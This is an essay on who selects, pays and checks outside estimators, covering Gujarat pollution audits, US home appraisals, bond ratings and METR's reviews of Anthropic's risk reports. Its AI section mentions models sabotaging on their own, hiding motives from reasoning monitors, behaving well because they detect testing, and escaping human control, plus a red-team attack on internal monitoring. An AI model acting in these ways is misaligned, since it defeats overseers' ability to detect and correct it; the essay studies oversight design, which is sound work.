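The staged attacks suggested earlier for testing AI safeguards could work like a backtest. Suppose a developer stated that at most 1% of attacks would succeed, and outside testers ran 250 independent attacks. Eight successes would be as strong evidence against the developer's figure as eight exceptions are against a bank's.

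Passing such a test could give false reassurance, though. Banks had very few exceptions between 2002 and 2006, but their models did badly in the crisis. Similarly, safeguards that stop familiar attacks may fail against new ones.

Bank regulators later limited how much a bank could gain from a low estimate. Such limits may be easier to apply to catastrophic risk, because regulators don't have to wait for an outcome. A regulator could require certain safeguards for every model above a given level of capability, however low its developer rated the risk. The developer would then gain less from understating the risk, but it would also have less reason to make a model safer than the minimum, or to find out whether the model was that safe.

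## Who picks and pays the outside estimator

A regulator that doesn't trust a firm's own estimate can ask for an outsider's. But the outsider may also have a stake in the answer. An auditor who wants more work from a client has a reason to please it, and the inspectors in the car-auction experiment worked for a company that earned more when cars sold. Researchers have measured what happened when pollution auditors in India, home appraisers in the United States and a credit rating agency were chosen or paid differently.

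### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chose and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, while plants paid about $480 on average, so auditors lost money by doing honest work. Some probably reported readings they had never taken.

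Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half the plants, chosen at random, they assigned the auditor by lot and paid a flat $900 from a common fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The more accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

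The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a figure has reason to choose one that passes without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

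Under the new system, false readings of this kind fell to about 5%, a reduction of 81%. Some misreporting continued, as 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

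Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants'. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, which is twice the legal limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the overall figure to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, such as the plants' past violations.

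Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, because accurate audits changed behaviour only where a bad result carried a high risk of a severe penalty. The regulator ordered or threatened closure or disconnection in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants just above it.

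### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system got the whole package because the sample was too small to test each part alone. The parts probably also depend on one another, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $100 a year on each of 15 plants, and a plant that fails its audit takes its business elsewhere for three years. If six of the plants are over the limit, honest reports on all six cost the auditor $1,800. If the regulator bans dishonest auditors for three years, an auditor who lies risks losing $4,500, so lying is profitable whenever the chance of getting caught is below 40%. Random assignment removes the $1,800 loss, so even a small chance of getting caught makes honesty more profitable. But if nobody repeats the readings, the plant can bribe its assigned auditor, or the auditor can save money by not visiting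 the plant.

Higher pay cannot explain the improvement by itself. Real measurements cost auditors about $520 more per plant than invented ones, and the average fee rose by only $420. An auditor who expected no checks would have earned more by taking the larger fee and continuing to invent measurements.

Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. But the researchers did not randomise when the bonus began, and they introduced it by showing auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings. Auditors may have responded to this proof that somebody was comparing the figures as well as to the money. The repeat visits also seem to have mattered, since auditors under the old system became more accurate after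 the colleges had visited one of their plants.

The experiment didn't test random assignment separately, so it doesn't show what would happen if a regulator assigned auditors but never checked their work, or checked auditors whom the plants still chose. It also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. Still, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

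### How inflated home appraisals were

An American lender usually has an appraiser value a house before lending against it, because the house has to cover the debt if the borrower defaults. The appraiser compares the house with three to five similar ones that sold recently, and has plenty of freedom in choosing them. Until the rules changed, loan officers assigned the appraisals, and many of them earned more by making more loans. An appraiser whose valuation stopped a loan could expect fewer assignments.

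A home appraisal below the agreed price can make the sale fall through, while one slightly above it has no effect. *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) cites a study of loans from the early 1990s in which about 30% of appraisals exactly matched the price and only 5% were lower.

Appraisers have more room for error when an owner refinances, or replaces one mortgage with another, because there is no sale price to compare. *Collateral Valuation and Borrower Financial Constraints* (Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao, 2013) measured the bias by comparing refinance appraisals with the price when the same house later sold, adjusted for changes in local prices. It used more than a million pairs of transactions from 1990 to 2011. Appraisals were 4.6% too high when the owner wanted only a better rate or a different term, and 6.8% too high when the owner also wanted to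 take out cash. At 6.8%, a house worth $300,000 is appraised at about $320,000, and a loan that appears to be 80% of the house's value is actually about 85%.

The bias was larger where someone gained more from it. It was roughly two percentage points higher on loans arranged by brokers and other intermediaries, who sold every loan and did not bear the losses from default. It was smaller near the size limit for mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, could buy from lenders. An owner already close to that limit could not borrow much more by getting a higher valuation. For owners taking out cash, the bias was 6.9% well below the limit and 4.2% near it. For other owners, it was 4.8% well below the limit and 0.6% near it.

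Houses with large loans may differ in other ways, but appraisers who sincerely overvalued houses would have no obvious reason to do so less near a lending limit. This is better evidence of shading than anything in the art data. Lenders also charged more interest on loans with inflated appraisals, which suggests they knew about the inflation, much as the German banks seem to have known which of their loans were riskier than reported.

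### What the 2009 code changed

New York's attorney general alleged in a 2007 lawsuit that the bank Washington Mutual had pressed an appraisal company for high valuations and threatened to take its business elsewhere. The case led to the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac applied from May 2009 to the loans they bought. The code required lenders to separate the staff who made loans from those who dealt with appraisers, and barred anyone with an interest in the loan from trying to influence the valuation. This reform was much weaker than Gujarat's because the lender still chose the appraiser, directly or through an agent, and could decide who got the next job.

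House prices were falling when the code began, so a simple comparison of appraisals before and after would exaggerate its effect. Ding and Nakamura therefore compared purchases probably covered by the code to more expensive ones, which were more likely to involve loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. The table gives the shares for the six months before and after the code, leaving out April and May 2009.

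| | Probably covered, before | Probably covered, after | More expensive, before | More expensive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal below the agreed price | 11.0% | 15.2% | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| Appraisal more than 5% above it | 13.6% | 9.3% | 15.7% | 11.9% |

Low appraisals became more common in both groups, but the increase was about 1.5 percentage points larger in the covered group. After adjusting for the lender, the location and other factors, Ding and Nakamura put the difference at 2.1 points. The share of very high appraisals fell 1.2 points more in the covered group, though this result is barely statistically significant. The true effects may be larger, because fewer than a quarter of the mortgages in the more expensive group were too large for the code to cover. Even so, appraisals remained inflated on average.

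The code also led lenders to refuse more loans because the house seemed to be worth too little. Only about 3% of covered applications had failed for this reason before, and the code made such refusals 1.2 percentage points more common than they would otherwise have been. Ding and Nakamura suggest that the code may have worsened the fall in house prices by making mortgages harder to get during the crash. The new appraisals may still have been right, since a correct valuation can also stop a sale if the buyer has agreed to pay too much.

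Two studies of refinancing found fewer inflated appraisals after the code but disagree about defaults. Shi and Zhang (2015), in *Appraisal inflation*, compared refinance loans that went to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac with those that did not, and found lower default rates on the covered loans made after May 2009. Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao (2019), in *Can Regulation De-bias Appraisers?*, estimate that the code reduced inflated valuations by 16% at large lenders compared with small ones, but found that it increased defaults. The two studies use different comparison groups, which may explain the conflict. Both effects could also be real, because an honest valuation prevents some excessive loans but can raise the interest rate on the loans that go ahead, which makes them harder to repay.

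Congress replaced the code with similar rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then issued their own requirements, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2022) explains. The new rules did not end the bias. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2020), in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*, examined nine million refinance appraisals from 2013 to 2017. Each application began with an estimate of the house's value from the owner and loan officer, which nobody was allowed to give the appraiser. About 7.5% of appraisals matched it exactly, more than rounding or chance could explain, and these matches were concentrated among certain appraisers. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little also cite research showing that more than 90% of appraisals for purchases, where the appraiser can see the agreed price, were still at or above that price.

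### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, so it is closer to a risk report than a pollution reading is. Rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. According to an early summary by Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In the four years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

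*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's. When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once issuers paid both, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that promised higher fees or came from weaker borrowers. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain why other bonds were unaffected.

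But the comparison cannot show which level of ratings was right. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, in which case the higher ratings were an improvement. Deciding this requires a record of which companies defaulted.

More recent research also links ratings to the agency's interests. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite evidence that, within a single agency, a surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. A reviewer's role within a firm can therefore matter as well as who pays the firm.

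Charging investors instead does not make an agency neutral. An investor who already owns a bond would like a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply would prefer a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants' ratings tended to favour the client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The evidence is only preliminary, but the finding is plausible because any payer who stands to gain or lose money on an estimate gives the estimator a stake in something besides accuracy.

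The S&P case ran in the opposite direction from the other two, because it introduced a conflict of interest instead of reducing one:

| | Who selects | Who pays | Who checks the checker | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | The plant at first, then researchers by lot | The plant at first, then a common fund | The regulator at first, with little scrutiny, then colleges that repeated 20% of readings | False "within the limit" readings fell from 29% to 5%, and emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations |
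| US home appraisals | Loan officers at first, then separate staff or an outside company | The borrower, as part of the cost of the loan | Mainly the lender, though a later sale can reveal an error | Low appraisals rose by 2.1 points on purchases, and inflated valuations fell by 16% on refinancing |
| S&P bond ratings | Investors chose which ratings to buy, then issuers chose whom to hire | Investors at first, then issuers | No routine check, though defaults can reveal errors years later | Ratings rose to match Moody's where fees were higher or borrowers weaker |

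The largest improvement came in Gujarat, where selection, payment and checking all changed together. But pollution is also the easiest of the three to check, because a second person can repeat the reading within days, which nobody can do for a bond's chance of default. The appraisal code suggests that who pays matters less than who assigns the next job. Borrowers pay for appraisals but do not choose the appraiser, and in the Washington Mutual case the pressure came from a lender that could withdraw its business.

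### What an assigned outsider may not know

An outsider with no stake may also know less. After the code, many lenders began leaving the choice of appraiser to appraisal management companies. Ding and Nakamura report that these companies' share of appraisals in their data rose from about 4.5% in the second quarter of 2009 to nearly 48% at the end of 2011. The companies operate nationwide and usually pay appraisers less, so critics worry that they send people who don't know the area or don't spend enough time on the job. Appraisals that the main lenders ordered directly were 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points less likely to come in below the agreed price, but this doesn't show which group was more accurate.

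Very high valuations seem to have become rarer under the code, which suggests that it reduced the upward bias, although some appraisers may also have become too cautious. If the code had only made appraisers less well informed, their errors should have grown in both directions, and very high valuations should have become more common.

The evidence from credit ratings is less favourable to independence. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch as Jiang and colleagues and concludes that once issuers paid them, agencies became better at predicting defaults, compared with investor-paid agencies, and gave earlier warnings. The new fees may have paid for more analysis, or issuers may have shared more information with an agency they had hired. If so, the higher ratings were more informative and not just more flattering.

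Both findings can be true, because an estimate can be biased and still contain more information than an unbiased one. The average squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus the square of its random spread. Suppose an appraiser whom the lender chose is 6% too high on average, with a spread of 5%. An assigned appraiser has no bias but knows the area less well, so the spread is 10%:

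- The chosen appraiser's average squared error is 6² + 5² = 61.
- The assigned appraiser's is 0² + 10² = 100.

The chosen appraiser does better, and a lender that knew about the bias could subtract 6% and cut the error to 25. But that works only if the bias is constant. S&P's ratings rose for some bonds and not others, so lowering them all by the same amount would have made some less accurate.

A lender could instead average two assigned appraisals. If their errors are independent, the average squared error falls to 50, below the chosen appraiser's 61. Averaging two chosen appraisers helps less, because both want the next job and are likely to estimate too high. Their average squared error would be 36 + 12.5 = 48.5, and adding more appraisers could not reduce it below 36. With enough assigned appraisers, the error could in principle fall close to zero, if they don't all lack the same information.

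Automated valuations test this trade-off. A computer model has no client to please, but it can't detect a kitchen in disrepair. For refinancing, Krivorotov and Lacour-Little found that automated valuations and appraisals were about equally good at ranking loans by their risk of default, so the model's random errors did about as much harm as the appraisers' bias. They contrast this with research on purchases, where automated valuations predicted default better than appraisals did. Appraisers see the agreed price in a purchase, and their tendency to confirm it may keep much of what they learn by visiting the house out of their appraisals.

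Auditors assigned in Gujarat needed little knowledge of a particular client, because they all used the same standard procedures to measure the same pollutants. Duflo and colleagues accept that complex work is different. A financial auditor has to spend time learning a client's books, so they suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A reviewer of AI models would probably need time to learn a developer's systems too. But longer assignments also carry a risk, since other researchers they cite doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. A fixed term of several years with no renewal, which none of these studies tested, would give the outsider time to learn without letting the client offer or withhold the next contract.

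## Outside review of AI developers' risk estimates

AI developers have begun to let outsiders check their risk estimates, though the developers have mostly chosen those outsiders themselves. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk assessments five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Each review lets readers compare an outsider's view of a risk with the developer's, much as researchers could compare two agencies' ratings of the same bond.

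The series runs from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and the table covers four of its five reviews. Sabotage means harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own, and automated research means AI models doing research and development in place of people.

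| Review | Risk | Anthropic's rating | METR's conclusion | Main faults or disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Three significant issues and nine minor ones, mostly about whether tests and monitors would catch hidden motives |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Several weak supporting claims |
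| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low | Agreed, but called the report's evidence inadequate | An uninformative staff survey, with a missing answer counted as a negative one |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of 15 July 2026 | Low | Agreed | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The other review, by Jurkovic and colleagues in October 2026, relied only on the text of Anthropic's August report. It is relevant here mainly because of the terms on which METR worked.

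### What METR disputed

In October 2025, Anthropic supported its risk rating for Opus 4 by arguing that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. METR's main objection was that a model might act on bad motives by something like instinct, without stating them in the written reasoning that monitors read. METR thought this was unlikely for Opus 4 and judged the model too limited to do much damage anyway, so it accepted the rating.

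The review also led Anthropic to correct a factual claim. If training punishes a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out, and monitors will find nothing. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not done this. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest error, since Anthropic itself found the evidence against its answer, but it might not have looked again if METR hadn't asked.

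METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one employee in five had known something that contradicted the company's answers, the chance of missing it would have been 80% with one interview and about 11% with ten.

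In March 2026 METR worried that Opus 4.6 might behave well in Anthropic's tests because it could tell it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there was more to find. It accepted the rating partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This was less reassuring than it seemed, because nobody yet knew about the January incident involving an early version of the same model.

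METR was harsher in its May review. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, and its summary of the results counted one missing answer as a negative one. A single miscount is little evidence of shading, because a careless mistake would favour the company about half the time. METR objected more to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and unsuitable framing. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

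On the report's evidence alone, METR "would likely disagree" with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including the results of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A rating can turn out to be right even if the developer had too little evidence for it at the time. METR reviewed Opus 4.6 after people had begun using it, so neither the March nor the May review could have affected Anthropic's decision to release it.

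### The early-warning threshold

By November METR had far more access. It agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The threshold seems to be the one in Anthropic's policy for when AI has dramatically accelerated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI's contribution must plausibly explain the increase.

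In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the confidential version, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR concluded only that Anthropic had plausibly met it, which does not mean it probably had. Still, METR and Anthropic differed about a defined threshold while agreeing on the vaguer word "low". If that pattern holds, a reviewer's agreement with a one-word rating may hide disagreements that a more precise claim would reveal.

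### Why agreement is weak evidence

Four acceptances in a row are only weak reassurance, because they could easily happen even if METR often disagreed with such ratings. A reviewer that rejected a third of them would still accept four in a row about one time in five. Two of the four also concern the same model, so they are not all separate tests of Anthropic's judgement.

The ratings are so coarse that two people can accept the same one while holding different estimates of the risk. Suppose "very low" covers anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A developer that believes the risk is 1 in 50,000 and a reviewer who believes it is 1 in 2,000 would both accept the rating, although the reviewer's figure is 25 times higher. METR's October 2025 review describes the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed conclusions.

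METR also read Anthropic's rating before giving its own view. Home appraisers who know the agreed price seldom value a home below it, and a developer's rating could similarly shift a reviewer's estimate toward it, even if the reviewer has no wish to please the developer. A reviewer could avoid this by writing down a probability before seeing the developer's figure.

Even with blind numerical estimates, detecting a bias would take a long time. Suppose a developer's figures average half of an outside reviewer's, and honest disagreement is typically a factor of ten in either direction. A researcher would need nearly 90 pairs of estimates to have a good chance of detecting the bias. At METR's rate of five reviews in 13 months, collecting them would take almost 20 years. If honest disagreement were typically only a factor of three, about 20 pairs would be enough.

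The researcher would then know how far the developer's and reviewer's estimates differ, but not which was right. Both could make the same mistake, because METR relies heavily on information from Anthropic. In October 2025, it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. The reviews also cover only misalignment and automated research, so they leave out what The Next Web considers the most serious disclosure in the August report, the missing bioweapon filters.

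### Control over publication

The terms of METR's work affect both what it can find out and what readers can learn from it:

| Review | What METR had | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and conversations with staff | Checked the text under a confidentiality agreement and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials | Not given in METR's summary |
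| May 2026 | Non-public materials and answers to questions | Not given in METR's summary |
| October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact, and removed much of the key evidence |

Anthropic had more control over a shorter evaluation in September. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but also had ten working days to run its own tests. METR drafted a summary for the model's system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

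A veto can matter even when the developer never uses it, because a reviewer who wants to publish may soften a criticism in advance. If the developer does use it, readers will not hear of the suppressed review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they kept all their conclusions after Anthropic's comments and made only minor changes, such as clearer wording. In October 2025, METR understood the purpose of Anthropic's check to be protecting confidential information, not approving conclusions.

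Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can now publish without a veto, but Anthropic can still require some redactions. In the first large assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing.

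Anthropic's reason is serious, since details of how to speed up AI research could help rivals do the same. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what it showed, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. METR's review helps outsiders who trust METR more than Anthropic, but they cannot check its reasoning.

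A published review can also understate how much the reviewer achieved. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the final version. Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points in the meantime. Someone who read only the published review might miss most of that improvement.

### Whether companies respond

Such private corrections complicate the best available count of how companies respond to outsiders, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. The study covers 449 reports on advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings. It classes 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a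 credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks.

They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of these (86%). A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding.

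The 86% may therefore overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because it counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly dealt with 100 of the 154, only 30% of the significant findings would have gone unaddressed. Companies may have security reasons for keeping some fixes quiet, but customers and regulators then can't tell a repaired flaw from a neglected one.

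Governments did not make up for this. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings but took binding action in only one case. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that could expect a severe penalty for a bad result. If that holds for AI, more accurate reviews may change little unless a bad result has a fixed consequence. The Belfer researchers recommend formal rules for company responses and follow-up checks, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs and transport. But their study measures reactions to findings about AI models, so it does not show whether outside review makes a developer's own risk estimates more accurate.

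### The arrangements on offer

Outsiders still do a minority of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear for several developers, and some of them receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Several plans would give outsiders a larger role, and they differ in who selects and pays the reviewer:

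| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 pledge | Each company | Each company | No stated minimum |
| Licensed verification bodies | Usually the developer, from bodies that the state has licensed | Usually the developer | Enough to audit how the developer manages risk |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Varies, but METR takes no fee | Close to an employee's |
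| Common fund | The fund | Companies and donors, through the fund | Secure access to models and information |

### Auditors by the end of December

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The White House published the deadline on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms. By 31 December, each company is also to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

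The pledge covers six large companies within weeks, while a statute could take years. But the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company can presumably choose its own auditor.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Cotra's doubts about verifying companies' safety claims apply to auditors too, since researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor could still check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised.

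### Licensed verification bodies

Under another plan, governments would set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than the companies do, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. The private organisations could compete to develop better standards and revise them more quickly.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions of outside review. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed bodies to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that allows up to five such bodies. Their certificates would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it. A California bill that would have shielded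 certified developers from some lawsuits failed this session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

AI Frontiers objects that in these plans developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. A body that set demanding standards could lose its client to a more lenient rival, so competition might lower standards instead of raising them. This risk may be greater than in most audit markets because there are so few clients. If five developers needed certificates and five bodies held licences, the average body would have one client and would lose all its business if that client left.

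A licence partly counters that pressure, because a body caught approving unsafe practices could lose the right to do business. This threat works only if somebody checks the certificates. Regulators could also have developers pay for the review but assign a licensed body at random, since the appraisal evidence suggests that who chooses the reviewer matters more than who pays. AI Frontiers argues instead for requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers have their own money at risk.

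### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the information and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

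Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this kind of access. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, but a model can do serious damage earlier, while the developer is using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can test those from outside. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but METR's experience supports the argument too. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

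In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) thinks it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from developers but, as it confirms, accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10m of METR's funding, through an intermediary, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but has no proof that the foundation meant the money for METR.

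Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away, while Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement.

METR's conduct gives less support to the objection about social ties. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and it published its doubts about the early-warning threshold two weeks before the company went public, when bad news could have cost the company money. A reviewer chosen by a developer can evidently criticise that developer in public. But METR charges no fee, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how a commercial auditor that needs the contract would behave.

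Someone outside a company's management could choose the reviewer without any new law. Zvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, may request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Having several evaluators inside one company would also let them repeat one another's work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and expertise important alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about a role.

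### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. Leading developers would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Donors could also contribute. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that contribution would have been roughly $10m to $50m for a top company, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

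An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set minimum qualifications for assessors. Assessors would move to another company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. An assessor could then criticise a developer without losing its next contract, as long as developers did not gain control of the fund. This is a real risk because Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

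The proposal does not include Gujarat's repeat checks, which could be as important as the choice of assessor. A second team could estimate the risk from the same evidence without seeing the first team's answer. If each review cost $2m, a $20m fund could pay for eight reviews and have a second team repeat two of them.

A fund also cannot make a developer give assessors access to its systems. A developer that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could stop contributing, or it could give the assessor less information than it gives a reviewer it trusts, leaving the assessor independent but poorly informed. To prevent both, legislators would have to make contributions compulsory and require developers to give every assigned assessor the same access.

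## Legal liability and insurance as checks on self-estimates

A court can, at least in principle, make a developer pay for skewing its risk estimate, whereas an outside reviewer can only criticise it. A scoring rule penalises forecasters whenever they miss, but liability for a misleading forecast should fall only on those who were dishonest or careless. A developer that sincerely and reasonably puts a risk at 1% would owe nothing for the forecast if the disaster happened, though it might still owe damages for the disaster itself. This is fairer than scoring, but it requires a court to find out what the developer believed.

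### What a dishonest forecast should cost

A developer that publishes a dishonest forecast can expect to pay

chance of the disaster × chance that the injured win in court × amount they collect.

A wide gap between the forecast and the developer's belief should be easier to prove than a narrow one, so expected damages should rise with the gap. Suppose a developer believes a risk is 5%, gains $25m for each percentage point it takes off the published figure, and would owe $10bn if it lost in court. Publishing 1% gains it $100m. If the injured would have a 50% chance of winning, the expected damages are $250m (5% × 50% × $10bn), which exceeds the gain. Publishing 4% gains it $25m, but the injured might have only a 2% chance of proving so small a misstatement. The expected damages are then $10m, so the developer still profits from understating the risk.

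A disaster is poor evidence that the developer's published estimate was dishonest. Suppose that nine in ten developers that publish a 1% risk of disaster believe it, that the tenth believes its risk is 5%, and that all of them are right about their own risk. If one of them then has a disaster, there is a 64% chance that it was honest, because honest developers are more common. To show dishonesty, the injured would need evidence of what the developer's staff believed, such as an internal estimate of 5%. A cautious legal department might therefore discourage staff from writing such estimates down, and researchers would lose the best evidence for detecting shading.

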